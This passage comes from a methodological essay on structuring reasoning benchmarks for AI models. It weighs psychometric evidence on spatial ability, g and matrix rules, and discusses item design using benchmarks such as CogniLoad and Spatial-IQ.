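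| Malanchini and colleagues | 2,660 twins aged 19 to 22, of whom 1,978 took every test | 16, including navigation | Three factors, correlating 0.73 to 0.95 |

The last study is the most thorough, and its details matter because people often cite it as proof that spatial ability is a single thing. The twins played a detective game, set in virtual streets, that tested skills such as map reading, remembering a route and finding the way by landmarks. Most had taken the other ten tests, such as paper folding and rotating shapes, at least five months earlier. All 16 tests correlated positively with one another, between 0.17 and 0.56.

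Malanchini and colleagues first tried to explain these correlations with a single factor, but it fitted poorly, scoring 0.890 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want about 0.95. A model with one factor for each set of tests scored 0.958. They set it aside because the two sets differed in format and administration as well as content, so the factors might reflect only the difference between the game and the earlier tests. A model that grouped the tests by theory into orientation and object manipulation, regardless of set, did not fit well.

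They settled on a model with three factors: navigation, object manipulation and visualisation. It scored 0.953, slightly below the model they had rejected. The visualisation factor is the most interesting because it combined tests of scanning and perspective taking from both sets. Participants met the same kind of problem in two very different formats, months apart, and their scores were still correlated. An evaluator should want this kind of evidence for any of the four levels.

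The three factors correlated so strongly that Malanchini and colleagues placed a general spatial factor above them, which is the "unitary structure" in their title. It accounts for 79% of the variation in navigation, 69% in object manipulation and all of it in visualisation. But this model fits exactly as well as the model with three correlated factors, because three correlations among factors can be rewritten as three loadings on a higher factor without changing the predictions. (The loadings for navigation and object manipulation are the square roots of 0.79 and 0.69, about 0.89 and 0.83. Their product, 0.74, is the model's implied correlation between the two.) So the data show that the three abilities overlap heavily, but whether to call them one ability with three parts or three closely related abilities is largely a matter of preference.

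The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hegarty and Waller's 0.81 lies inside the range that Malanchini and colleagues found, and most of the correlations in the smaller studies are not far from it. One side stresses that a correlation of 0.8 is below 1, while the other stresses how high it is.

Some apparent splits may also come from unreliable tests. Uttal and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes take a low correlation between two tests as a sign of two abilities, when the real reason is that one or both tests give inconsistent results. The standard formula is

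observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between a test and a repeat of it. The six tests in the virtual environment had an average reliability of 0.74, so two of them would correlate at only about 0.74 even if they measured the same ability. If the true correlation were 0.81, the observed correlation would be about 0.60. Correlations between factors largely avoid this problem, because a factor contains only what several tests share. This is partly why the factors correlate much more strongly than the individual tests.

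It is unclear which ability perspective-taking tests measure. Uttal and colleagues mention a recent comparison of four common tests, in which one measured a different skill from the other three. *Beyond traditional assessments of cognitive status* (2026) found that a perspective-taking task shared a factor with a general screening test of cognitive function, not with the navigation tasks. A low score on that task could therefore reflect weak general ability as easily as a specifically spatial weakness.

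The number of parts matters less to the four-level scheme than whether spatial ability adds anything to *g*, and the evidence that it does is encouraging. Rimfeld and colleagues found that a model with separate factors for spatial and general ability fitted better than one with general ability alone. The twins also allow a genetic comparison. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. Malanchini and colleagues estimated that 45% of the genetic variation in the general spatial factor was independent of *g*. They measured *g* with verbal and non-verbal tests, but no spatial tests, taken between the ages of 7 and 16.

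Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik added two tests of word meaning to their seven spatial tests and found one higher-order factor behind both kinds. They interpret it as a general capacity for "mental manipulation", but it may simply be *g*. Either way, much of what spatial tests measure is not spatial. The twin studies drew on the same national cohort and shared ten tests, so they are weaker evidence than independent studies would be.

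AI evaluators have often adopted the finer divisions anyway. *OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that accept images, cites psychological research on "partly independent" human faculties and divides spatial reasoning into four dimensions with 50 subtypes. A single spatial score has a better basis. "Partly independent" is a fair description of factors that correlate 0.8, but it is weak support for reporting four spatial scores as if they were four abilities, and no support for reporting 50.

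Even that score has a limitation, because the human tests in these studies mostly use shapes, drawings and virtual streets rather than verbal descriptions like the one in the cup question.

### What people's scores suggest about the other levels

*Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* (2017) reports that when reasoning tests form groups beyond *g*, they tend to group both by material (words, numbers or pictures) and by operation (such as memorising or reasoning). The spatial level corresponds roughly to one kind of material. Attribute and conceptual reasoning correspond to neither a material nor an operation, because a rule about colour or categories can appear in words or pictures, and the solver can either discover it or apply it.

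Psychologists also sometimes combine series and classification tasks into a single score. The Leiter-3, an intelligence test for children, has parts called "Sequential Order" and "Classification Analogies", which come close to the sequential and conceptual levels. The test combines them with two other parts into a single IQ score. In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) gave children 12 items on continuing a series and 14 on finding the odd one out, all modelled on Cattell's tests, and averaged the two results to measure fluid reasoning. Averaging doesn't prove that the two skills are the same, but it would be an odd choice if psychologists thought they were separate abilities.

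Studies of how people solve series suggest why the two might go together. Take the series 2, 4, 5, 3, 5, 6. The solver looks for relations between neighbouring numbers, notices that the pattern repeats every three numbers, works out that each group of three is one higher than the last, and concludes that the next number is 4. Matrix puzzles also involve comparing neighbouring elements and working out how they change. Only the search for a repeating period is special to series. Kyllonen and colleagues report that in both kinds of test, difficulty depends heavily on how much the solver must keep in mind at once.

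This points to working memory, which matters even more for questions about a changing state. To answer the lamp question, a person has to remember whether the lamp is on and update that memory after each press. Some researchers think working memory and fluid reasoning are the same ability, but a meta-analysis that Kyllonen and colleagues cite found a correlation of only 0.63. That allows for a separate score, but the score would measure working memory, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it would also predict how well people continue a series of letters.

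The conceptual level has a similar problem with knowledge. "Doctor is to patient as teacher is to whom?" requires the solver to know what doctors and teachers do. In people, tests that depend on learned knowledge form a separate factor called comprehension-knowledge. If scores on conceptual questions separated from scores on attribute questions, the most likely explanation would be that one set used words and the other used shapes. To show that the type of rule also mattered, a researcher would have to test both kinds of rule with both words and shapes and find that the type of rule still affected scores.

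### Why a factor need not be a mechanism

Even if a well-designed study found four factors, they might not correspond to four mental processes. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* (2017) makes this point about both general and narrower factors. Carroll had tried in earlier work to identify the elementary mechanisms underlying the factors. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) quotes a researcher who talked with Carroll and came away worried that nobody knew much about them.

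Rotation and perspective taking show that two abilities can rely on different processes and still be correlated across people. Negen (2025), in *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, examined how performance changes as the angle increases. When people imagine an object turning, performance changes with the angle in a straight line. When they imagine moving around the scene themselves, the line has a notch. A second experiment confirmed that the two curves differ in shape, not just in steepness. Negen concludes that the processes are fundamentally different. Yet people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, which is why factor studies have such trouble separating them.

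Two theories explain how correlations like these could arise without a single general ability. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, holds that every test needs several processes. Some are specific to a kind of material, such as rotating an image. Others are executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and many different tests draw on them. Strength in one kind of process cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. If a person has a 0.5 chance of getting the executive part of a rotation question right and a 0.9 chance with the spatial part, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 0.5. The same executive weakness also lowers the person's verbal scores, so verbal and spatial scores correlate. Like Thomson's model with its pool of small causes, the theory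 has no general ability, because there are several executive processes and different tests use different selections of them.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations through development. Skills start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out what more words mean. The simplest version has two skills. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels they would reach on their own, and let m be the strength of the help each gives the other. Growth stops when

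skill 1 = K₁ + m × skill 2

skill 2 = K₂ + m × skill 1

Solving the two equations gives skill 1 = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²), and the same for skill 2 with K₁ and K₂ exchanged. Each skill's final level therefore depends on both starting limits. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the two skills have a correlation of 2m / (1 + m²). A modest m of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.38, which is typical of mental tests. With many skills that all help each other, a factor analysis would find a general factor even though the model contains no general ability.

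Many psychologists still think *g* is a real cause, and O'Brien and colleagues describe this as the dominant account. The twin studies give it some support, since many of the genetic influences on general ability also affected spatial ability, as expected if a single cause contributed to both. But Rimfeld and colleagues concede that genes could influence one skill early in life, and that skill could then drive the development of others. Mutualism predicts essentially this kind of development, which would produce the same genetic overlap.

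Even the psychologists behind CHC theory disagreed about whether there is a general factor, *g*. Carroll accepted it, while Horn and Cattell rejected it (*Giftedness*, 2026). McGrew, who combined their models, now leans towards rejecting it. In a recent interview that he announced in *Beyond IQ* (2026), he compares *g* to an engine's horsepower, which is a property of the whole engine rather than any one part.

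The dispute hardly matters for predicting people's scores, since all three accounts fit the basic pattern of correlations, but it does matter when an evaluator applies the categories to language models. Mutualism explains the correlations by how children develop, and process overlap theory explains them by limits of human executive control. If either is right, we have no particular reason to expect the same factors in a system that didn't develop like a child and doesn't have those limits.

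### Splitting problems into parts

Those who regard *g* as a real cause also have to say what it consists of. O'Brien and colleagues' candidates include working memory, processing speed and the less familiar ability to break a problem into manageable parts, which they call cognitive segmentation. They tested cognitive segmentation with 115 children aged 6 to 10 from four Irish primary schools.

Each child solved 20 small matrix puzzles by drawing the missing figure, with no time limit. Every figure had three features that changed according to different rules. In half the puzzles, all three features appeared together, as in an ordinary test. In the other half, each feature had its own small matrix, so the children did not have to separate the features themselves. The rules were equally complex in both versions, and drawing the answer piece by piece kept the demands on memory low.

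The children got 56% of the features right in the combined version and 89% in the separated one. Their most common mistake was to draw the wrong one of two alternatives shown in the puzzle. They made this mistake an average of 7.8 times each in the combined version and 1.7 times in the separated one. So the children could apply the rules well, and much of their difficulty was in picking out one rule at a time. An evaluator who had seen only the combined results might have concluded that they were poor at reasoning about shapes.

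An earlier experiment by John Duncan and colleagues had found much the same in adults. Adults with low fluid intelligence did badly on the combined version, but most of their errors disappeared when the features were separate. This suggested that segmentation might explain why some people score higher than others. Among the children, however, those with lower fluid reasoning gained no more from the separated version than those with higher fluid reasoning. This was true even though scores on the separated version were close to the maximum, which should have limited the stronger children's gains and made the weaker ones appear to benefit more.

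Segmentation therefore explains much of why children find these puzzles hard, but not why some children do better than others. A step that nearly everyone finds equally hard can greatly lower test scores without showing up as a factor.

Questions at one of the four levels might combine more rules than questions at another. If each spatial question had three rules and each attribute question had one, a gap between the two scores could come entirely from segmentation.

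### Evidence from the brain

Brain evidence can in principle show that two abilities are distinct even when they correlate. The clearest case is a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first ability and keeps the second, while another patient shows the reverse. Researchers can also scan healthy people's brains to see which areas are active during different tasks.

In their review, Malanchini and colleagues report that mental rotation mainly involves the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. Learning the layout of a large space depends more on the hippocampus and the medial temporal lobes, which are deeper inside. This supports a distinction between mentally manipulating objects and finding one's way. However, damage to the areas involved in navigation usually causes memory problems that go well beyond space. These patients do not show that navigation is a separate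 spatial ability, because they may have lost something more general that navigation depends on.

The scans also don't show whether scores on two tasks go together, which is what an evaluator needs to know. Tasks that use different parts of the brain can still have correlated scores, as rotation and navigation did among the twins. None of this work compares attribute, sequential and conceptual rules, so it gives no reason to separate those levels.

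### A verdict on each level

Kyllonen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of construct, which helps in judging the four levels. Researchers discover some constructs, such as fluid ability, by noticing that test scores correlate. They define others by listing the parts, as when they combine income, education and occupation into socioeconomic status, and nobody has to show that these parts reflect a single hidden cause. An evaluator can always define a level as a list of question types, but predicting performance on other tasks requires an ability of the first kind.

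The spatial level has the strongest case for being a distinct ability. Large studies find that spatial tests share variance beyond *g*, even when their formats differ widely. One overall spatial score is easier to defend than separate scores for rotation, visualisation and orientation, although a separate navigation score might be justified if the intended use depends on navigation. The evidence comes from tests that use pictures and virtual environments, so questions that describe a layout in words need separate evidence that they measure the same ability.

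The sequential level should probably be split in two, because continuing a series is a form of induction in people, while keeping track of a changing state depends largely on working memory. Carroll's "sequential reasoning" doesn't support either level. An evaluator interested in stock counts would do better to drop the series questions and call the remaining score "state tracking".

There is no good evidence that attribute reasoning is a separate human ability. Tests of attribute reasoning measure induction well, but so do tests with other kinds of rule. The attribute level is still useful as a category of content and can serve as a baseline. If a model can find a rule about colour but not one about position in otherwise identical puzzles, that difference is informative.

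The conceptual level is the hardest to defend as it stands. Concept formation belongs with induction, but verbal analogies also depend on learned knowledge, so a single score would mix induction with knowledge. Pictures and invented words would reduce the role of knowledge, but the questions might then measure the same ability as the attribute-level questions. Only a study that varied the rule and the material separately could show whether people have a distinct ability to reason about categories and roles.

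## Defining the four levels and writing test items

An evaluator who keeps the four levels despite the uneven evidence from people has to define exactly which questions belong to each. Two people using the same definition should assign a question to the same level. Otherwise, a model may score low on spatial questions only because someone labeled the hard questions "spatial".

Benchmark writers often neglect this step. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions contested, because the term (such as "harmlessness") had many possible meanings or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. These figures are approximate because agreement between reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 out of 1 after correcting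 for chance.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark writers to say what an ability excludes as well as what it includes. For disputed terms, they suggest defining the term by what it is not, for example by stating that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Exclusions matter for the four levels because most questions involve more than one level.

### A working definition for each level

Some of the sample questions in the opening example required the solver to discover a rule. These replacements all state whatever rule or facts the solver needs:

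- Attribute: A badge opens a door if it is blue and has one star. Which badge opens the door: a blue one with two stars, a red one with one star or a blue one with one star?
- Spatial: The well is north of the gate, and the barn is east of the gate. In which direction from the barn is the well?
- Sequential: Ann is wearing green socks and a white hat. First, everyone in green socks puts on a red hat. Then everyone in a red hat puts on blue socks. What colour are Ann's socks now?
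- Conceptual: A guard is anything that keeps something else from harm. A dog drives a wolf away from a lamb. Which animal is the guard?

The answers are the blue badge with one star, north-west, blue and the dog.

A definition is easier to apply when it comes with a test. The evaluator changes one thing in a question and checks whether the correct answer changes too.

| Level | The answer depends on | Inclusion rule: this change must be able to alter the answer | Borderline case |
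|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property that one object has by itself | Giving an object a different colour, size or number of marks | "The larger star" |
| Spatial | Position, orientation or containment | Moving or turning an object | The direction of a single arrow |
| Sequential | The order in which events happen | Exchanging two events | The series 2, 4, 6 |
| Conceptual | A category or role | Exchanging two roles, so that the wolf protects the lamb from the dog | "Which of these is made of metal?" |

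As a second test, the answer to a conceptual question must keep the same role when the objects change. If a lid, dust and a lens replace the dog, wolf and lamb, the answer should change from the dog to the lid, which is now the guard.

Some decisions about borderline cases are arbitrary. "The larger star" compares two objects, so it is not a property of either one, and the safest choice is to leave such questions out. An arrow's direction is a property of one object, but it belongs at the spatial level because that level already includes orientation. The series 2, 4, 6 contains no events, and continuing a series is a form of induction in people, so it does not belong at the sequential level. The metal question is an attribute question if it states what each thing is made of. If the solver has to know that spoons are usually metal, it is a conceptual question and also tests knowledge.

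The lamp question from the opening example fails the sequential test. Its three presses are identical, so swapping two of them changes nothing, and the solver only needs to notice that three is odd. The socks question passes because swapping its two events changes the answer. Ann then has no red hat when the rule about red hats applies, and she ends up in green socks.

The socks question still isn't purely sequential, because its answer also changes if Ann starts in red socks. A changing state is always the state of something, usually a property or a location, so questions about changing states nearly always include content from another level. The best remedy is a baseline question with only one event: "Everyone in green socks puts on a red hat. What colour is Ann's hat?" A model that fails the baseline has a problem unrelated to order.

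### Content and abstraction

"Attribute", "spatial" and "sequential" describe what a rule is about, but "conceptual" mostly describes how well a rule carries over to new material. The spatial relation "left of" carries over from cups to houses just as well as "guard" carries over from dogs to lids.

A question can therefore be spatial and abstract at once. Suppose a bakery stands between two taller buildings, and a shelf holds five books of different heights. Which book corresponds to the bakery? The rule is about position, but the solver has to transfer it from a street to a shelf. This question fits two of the four levels, and the scheme gives no principle for choosing between them. A grid with content on one axis and degree of abstraction on the other would be more accurate.

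Research on people supports keeping the two apart. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) reproduces a map of the tests that 241 high-school students took. Tests with strongly correlated scores lie close together on the map. Simple tests lie near the edge, in separate verbal, numerical and spatial clusters. Complex reasoning tests lie near the centre and correlate highly whatever their content, with Raven's Progressive Matrices in the middle.

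If models resembled these students, the difficulty of the questions would affect whether the test could distinguish the four levels. Simple questions might give a distinct score for each level, while complex ones might measure much the same thing at every level. And if the spatial questions were simple and the conceptual ones complex, the difference between their scores could reflect complexity alone.

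The word "levels" also implies an order that the definitions don't require, with attribute reasoning at the bottom and conceptual reasoning at the top. In the opening example, Model B got two of ten sequential questions right and eight of ten conceptual ones. If real models had profiles like that, sequential reasoning could hardly be a step toward conceptual reasoning. "Content types" would be a more neutral name, at least until someone tests the order.

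### Sorting the rules of Raven's matrices

Raven's matrices are a good trial for the definitions because psychologists have studied their rules so closely. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students who thought aloud while solving 34 of these problems. They found five types of rule, which fit the four levels badly:

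| Rule | What happens along a row | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A value stays the same, then changes in the next row | Attribute for shape, spatial for position or orientation |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A value goes up or down from each cell to the next, as in one, two, three squares | Attribute for size or number, spatial for position |
| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two cells combine to make the third, or the second is taken away from the first | Spatial, if placing figures together counts as position |
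| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each, such as a diamond, a triangle and a square | Attribute, although the rule concerns the whole row |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two cells and is missing from the third | Conceptual, if only because it is the most abstract |

The sorting fails because the five types describe the form of a change, while the four levels describe what changes. A progression has the same form whether it governs a square's size or its position. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* includes location and orientation, as well as texture and number, among the attributes in this account of Raven's matrices, so the word "attribute" covers much of the spatial level too.

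Some problems have no single correct description. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a row with arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. A solver can treat these as a list of three values that each appear once, or as a movement in space, with one arrow turning 120 degrees clockwise at each step.

Students differed in the same way. In 21 of the 34 problems, some students described a transformation and others a distribution of values. The error rate was 31% for transformations and 53% for distributions. The highest-scoring students gave 3.6 transformations for every distribution, while the lowest-scoring students gave equal numbers of each. If the level of a problem depended on how the solver saw it, the same problem could be at one level for strong solvers and another for weak ones. An evaluator therefore has to classify each problem by the rule its writer used, and accept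 that some solvers will use another.

Later test builders have not agreed on a single list either. *Multi-method validation of the new computerized test of fluid intelligence MatriKS* sorts rules into five broad categories, including "visuospatial transformation" and "directional logic". *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* describes 220 problems built from six rules, one of which removes any element that appears in both of the first two cells. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* presents a taxonomy for difficult matrices that separates five rules of change from four principles of design. This separation is sensible because it lets a writer make a problem harder without changing its rule.

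Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of rules in a problem on Raven's test, leaving out constant ones, explained 57% of the variation in error rates. Students made errors on 6% of problems with a single progression, 17% of those with one addition or subtraction, and 29% of those with one distribution of three values. Problems with three or four rules had error rates between 56% and 66%. The distribution of two values appeared only in these problems, so we can't tell from the error rates whether it is hard because it is abstract or because it always comes with other rules.

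Carpenter and colleagues attribute the effect of extra rules largely to the need to keep track of goals, such as remembering which features still need an explanation. They wrote a program that solved 32 of the 34 problems. When they altered it so that holding more than three rules pushed some of its goals out of memory, it solved 11 fewer. In a separate experiment with 45 students, errors on Raven's test correlated 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The students had already learned a strategy for the puzzle, so they had many subgoals to keep in mind but little to discover.

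The number of rules therefore has to be the same at each of the four levels.

### Isolating one ability

The simplest way to isolate an ability is to write questions in pairs that differ only in the rule:

- The cup is left of the plate, and the plate is left of the fork. Which is furthest to the right?
- Ann washed the cup before the plate, and the plate before the fork. Which did she wash last?

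Both items use the same objects and logic, and the answer to both is the fork. If a model does worse on the first kind across many such pairs, neither the objects nor the logic can explain the difference. The wording still might, since the model could have trouble with the phrase "left of". Bean and colleagues recommend including varied phrasings because small changes in a prompt can affect a model's answers. Here the writer could use "west of" in some pairs and "after" in others.

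Matrices allow the same kind of comparison. A progression can govern the size of a square in one problem and its position in another, with everything else unchanged. Software makes such pairs easy to produce. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* describes a program that builds matrices by combining rules, and the sample problem from MatriKS has one rule each for shape, filling and size.

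Existing questions are much harder to match. Bean and colleagues point out that when a mathematics exam bans calculators, the exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on a benchmark that reuses the exam cannot be used to predict how a model will do with larger numbers. A set of old spatial puzzles and a set of old word problems will differ in many such ways, most of which nobody recorded.

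To find out whether two abilities interfere with each other, the evaluator can cross two levels in a grid:

| | Order doesn't matter | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| No layout | Ann is wearing green socks and a red hat. What colour is her hat? | The question about Ann's socks |
| Layout | The question about the well and the barn | A robot at a gate faces north. It moves forward one square, turns right and moves forward one square. In which direction from the gate is it? |

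The robot ends up north-east of the gate. If it turned right before moving forward twice, it would end up due east, so the answer depends on both the layout and the order of the moves. The question about Ann's hat is a baseline that tests whether the model can read a simple description and answer in the required form.

The grid can also be used to predict scores on combined questions. Suppose a model completes the spatial step 80% of the time and the sequential step 70% of the time, and a combined question needs one of each. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model should get 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the combined questions right. If it gets only 40% right, combining the steps introduces further errors, as if it were a third step that succeeded 71% of the time (0.40 / 0.56 ≈ 0.71).

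Independence is a strong assumption, but this result doesn't depend on it. The model fails the spatial step on 20% of questions and the sequential step on 30%. If these failures never fall on the same question, the score is 50%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 70%. A score of 40% is outside this range, so it must have some other cause. A score of 52% would be much weaker evidence that combining the steps adds difficulty, because it is below the prediction of 56% but still possible without any added difficulty.

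The calculation assumes that each step is as hard in the combined question as it was alone. It also ignores lucky guesses, which would raise the score on combined questions and hide part of the drop caused by combining steps. Combined questions are also usually longer, and length alone can lower scores.

### Controlling length and distractors

Length is a particular problem at the sequential level, because a longer series of events gives the model more to track and more to read. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that sets these demands separately. Each puzzle describes several people, lists changes that the solver must apply in order, and then asks about one person. In one example, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. The first change is that everyone in green socks listens to electronic music, and the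 second affects only people in purple gloves who last listened to classical music. By then Brent has switched to electronic music, so the second change does not affect him.

The benchmark has three settings:

- Difficulty, *d*, runs from 1 to 10. It sets the number of features that each person has and the largest number of conditions in a statement. It also increases the number of people and the number of possible values for each feature.
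- Length, *N*, is the number of statements, from 20 to 250.
- The share of relevant statements, ρ, runs from 5% to 95%. A relevant statement changes the person in the question, and every other statement changes only other people.

The irrelevant statements are good distractors because they have the same form as the relevant ones. "Everyone in yellow gloves eats pizza" applies to Brent only if he is wearing yellow gloves at that point, so the solver has to keep track of what he is wearing. The solver doesn't have to keep track of anyone else, because no statement makes Brent's state depend on another person's. The extra people at a higher *d* therefore add less difficulty than they seem to.

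Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on 140 combinations of settings and found that puzzle length had the largest effect. GPT-5 answered every puzzle with 20 statements correctly but only 76% of those with 250. The only other model above 50% at that length was o3, with 68%, and most of the others scored between 20% and 30%. All of these models date from 2025, so puzzles would probably have to be longer to produce the same decline in current models.

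The paper summarises each model with an equation for the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For GPT-5 it is

log-odds = 17.34 − 0.39*d* − 5.11 log₁₀*N* − 7.04ρ + 5.62ρ²

With a difficulty of 5, a length of 100 and half the statements relevant (ρ = 0.5), the log-odds of a correct answer are 3.06, or a probability of 96%. Raising the length to 250 reduces this to 74%, and doubling the difficulty instead reduces it to 75%. A single score for "sequential reasoning" would not show which change caused the drop, although a developer might deal with the two in quite different ways.

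The length effect comes partly from a cap on text, not only from failures to track changes. Each model had a limit of 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) for the puzzle and its answer together. On the 350 puzzles with 250 statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded this limit 268 times and GPT-5 exceeded it 32 times. Gemini scored low at that length largely because it wrote so much.

Most models did worst when between a quarter and half of the statements were relevant. Kaiser and colleagues call this surprising, but the test settings may explain it. With the length fixed, a lower share of relevant statements means more distractors but also fewer changes to the person in the question. At 5% relevance, a puzzle with 20 statements contains only one change that matters. To isolate distraction, an evaluator should keep the number of relevant changes constant. For example, a 20-statement puzzle at 50%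 relevance and a 100-statement puzzle at 10% both contain ten relevant changes. The second puzzle adds only distractors, but they also make it longer. Replacing them with harmless filler would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

### Prerequisites

Arranging levels in a ladder implies that success at one level requires success at the level below. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such prerequisites within a single spatial task. Its main task comes from a children's intelligence test. The solver sees a picture of a stack of identical objects, such as boxes or cans, and says how many there are, including the hidden ones that must be holding others up.

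Rim and colleagues divided the task into nine smaller ones, such as counting the columns, the layers or the visible objects. Before analysing the results, they specified four relations among the tasks:

- Finding the top layer comes before finding the objects directly beneath it, which comes before finding the whole supporting column.
- Counting the columns and the layers helps in counting the visible objects.
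- Counting the columns and finding the supporting columns help in working out what is hidden.
- The visible objects and the hidden objects add up to the total.

They generated the scenes in a simulator, so the correct answers were known exactly, and used 3,000 views for the evaluation. The models answered every question separately, without seeing their earlier answers. People and models from early 2026 produced these results when they typed their answers:

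| | Total count | Visible count | Top layer | Total count when the visible and hidden answers were both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 76.8% | 96.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 21.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 17.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 15.7% | 26.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 36.6% | 56.2% |

The last column shows a real case like the invented example of 56% and 40%. In the scenes where Gemini got both parts of the sum right, it gave the correct total less than half the time. It may have counted the whole stack in some other way, or arrived at different numbers when it had to count both parts at once. Qwen's total score was only slightly higher than Gemini's, but Qwen nearly always got the total right when it had both parts right. However, Qwen's visible count was right in only 19.2% of scenes, probably the easier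 ones, so this result covers a minority of scenes.

The "hidden" question also differs slightly from the hidden part of the sum. Its answer is the number of visible objects resting directly on a hidden one, which undercounts the hidden objects when they are stacked on each other. In the 17.9% of views where this happened, adding the two correct answers would give too low a total.

The human results show that failing a smaller task doesn't prove that someone lacks the skill it is supposed to isolate. People gave the right total more often than the right visible count, and they counted the columns correctly only 63.4% of the time. If counting columns were a strict prerequisite, people could not do better on the tasks that depend on it. When they chose among pictures instead of typing a number, their accuracy rose to 93.6% for columns and 99.4% for visible objects. The typed versions of the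 smaller tasks evidently had difficulties of their own, perhaps in the definition of a column.

Rim and colleagues measured how well each relation held by how often the prerequisite was right when the higher task was right. This number can mislead when the prerequisite is easy. People counted the layers correctly 96.2% of the time, so the figure for layers would be about 96% even if layers had nothing to do with the higher task. A better measure is how much more often the higher task is right when the prerequisite is right than when it is wrong. After allowing for differences among scenes and respondents, this advantage was 20.2 percentage points for the visible count and 15.7 for the hidden one, which indicates real associations but far from strict requirements.

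Some results contradict the order. Qwen gave the correct number of objects directly beneath the top layer in 50.9% of scenes, but the correct number in the top layer in only 21.1%. It therefore got the later step right and the earlier one wrong in at least 29.8% of scenes, although the wording of the later question presupposes the earlier step. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are small whole numbers.

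The separation was even clearer after training. When Rim and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on total counts, its accuracy rose from 2.9% to 40.1%. But it never answered the hidden question correctly, and on 88% of the smaller questions it repeated the total. They rightly treat this as evidence about the model's responses, not its internal computation, because the training had taught it to reply with a total. Training on the smaller steps as well raised accuracy to 46.7%, and further training with rewards for correct totals raised it to 62.6%. The breakdown is useful for teaching the task, but this doesn't mean every solver has to follow it.

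The models may have scored low because they could not tell the identical objects apart. To check this, Rim and colleagues gave each object a distinct colour in some of the scenes and changed nothing else. On those scenes, Qwen's accuracy on the total count rose from 16.5% to 24.3%, Gemini's from 15.0% to 21.5% and Claude's from 14.3% to 21.6%. People scored 82.1% with the ordinary colours, so difficulty telling objects apart explains only a small part of the gap. The control does not remove every problem of perception, but it is a good example for other evaluators because it changes one demand of the task and keeps the correct answer the same.

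The same approach could test whether each of the four levels depends on the one before it. An evaluator would write an attribute question and a spatial question about each of many scenes, then count the scenes in which a model gets only one of them right. If attribute reasoning is a prerequisite for spatial reasoning, the model should almost never get only the spatial question right.

A model may get only the attribute question right more often than only the spatial one simply because the attribute questions are easier, so this pattern would not be enough to show that one skill is a prerequisite for the other. Suppose a model gets 90% of the attribute questions and 60% of the spatial questions right, and the two results are independent. In 100 scenes, it should get only the attribute answer right in 0.90 × 0.40 × 100 = 36, and only the spatial answer right in 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6. Evidence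 for a prerequisite would be a spatial-only count clearly below 6, and showing that reliably would take far more than 100 scenes.

The definitions give no particular reason to expect that each level, from attribute to spatial to sequential to conceptual, depends on the one before it. It is more plausible that steps within a single question depend on each other. A model that cannot tell what colour hat Ann puts on after one event is unlikely to follow two events, and a model that cannot work out where the well is relative to the barn will probably lose track of the robot.

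## Adapting human tests to AI models

Psychologists already have tests for many of these abilities, so an evaluator doesn't have to write every question from scratch. Besides writing the questions, psychologists choose how to show the materials, what instructions to give, whether people may take notes and which kind of answer to accept, and they usually assume that nobody has seen the items before. The evidence that a test measures a particular ability comes from people who took it under those conditions. A model takes the test under different conditions, and any of the differences can change what the score means.

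Researchers who study AI models with methods from psychology call their field machine psychology, as in *Machine Psychology* (2023). Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, argue that these methods suit models because psychologists developed them to study minds they could not observe directly. They also stress that a model's "umwelt", the way it perceives and interacts with the world, limits the tasks an evaluator can sensibly give it. *Is Machine Psychology here?* set out seven requirements for giving human tests to language models and used them to examine 25 studies. It found that the field lacked suitable ways to check reliability and construct validity.

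### Three human tests and ten models

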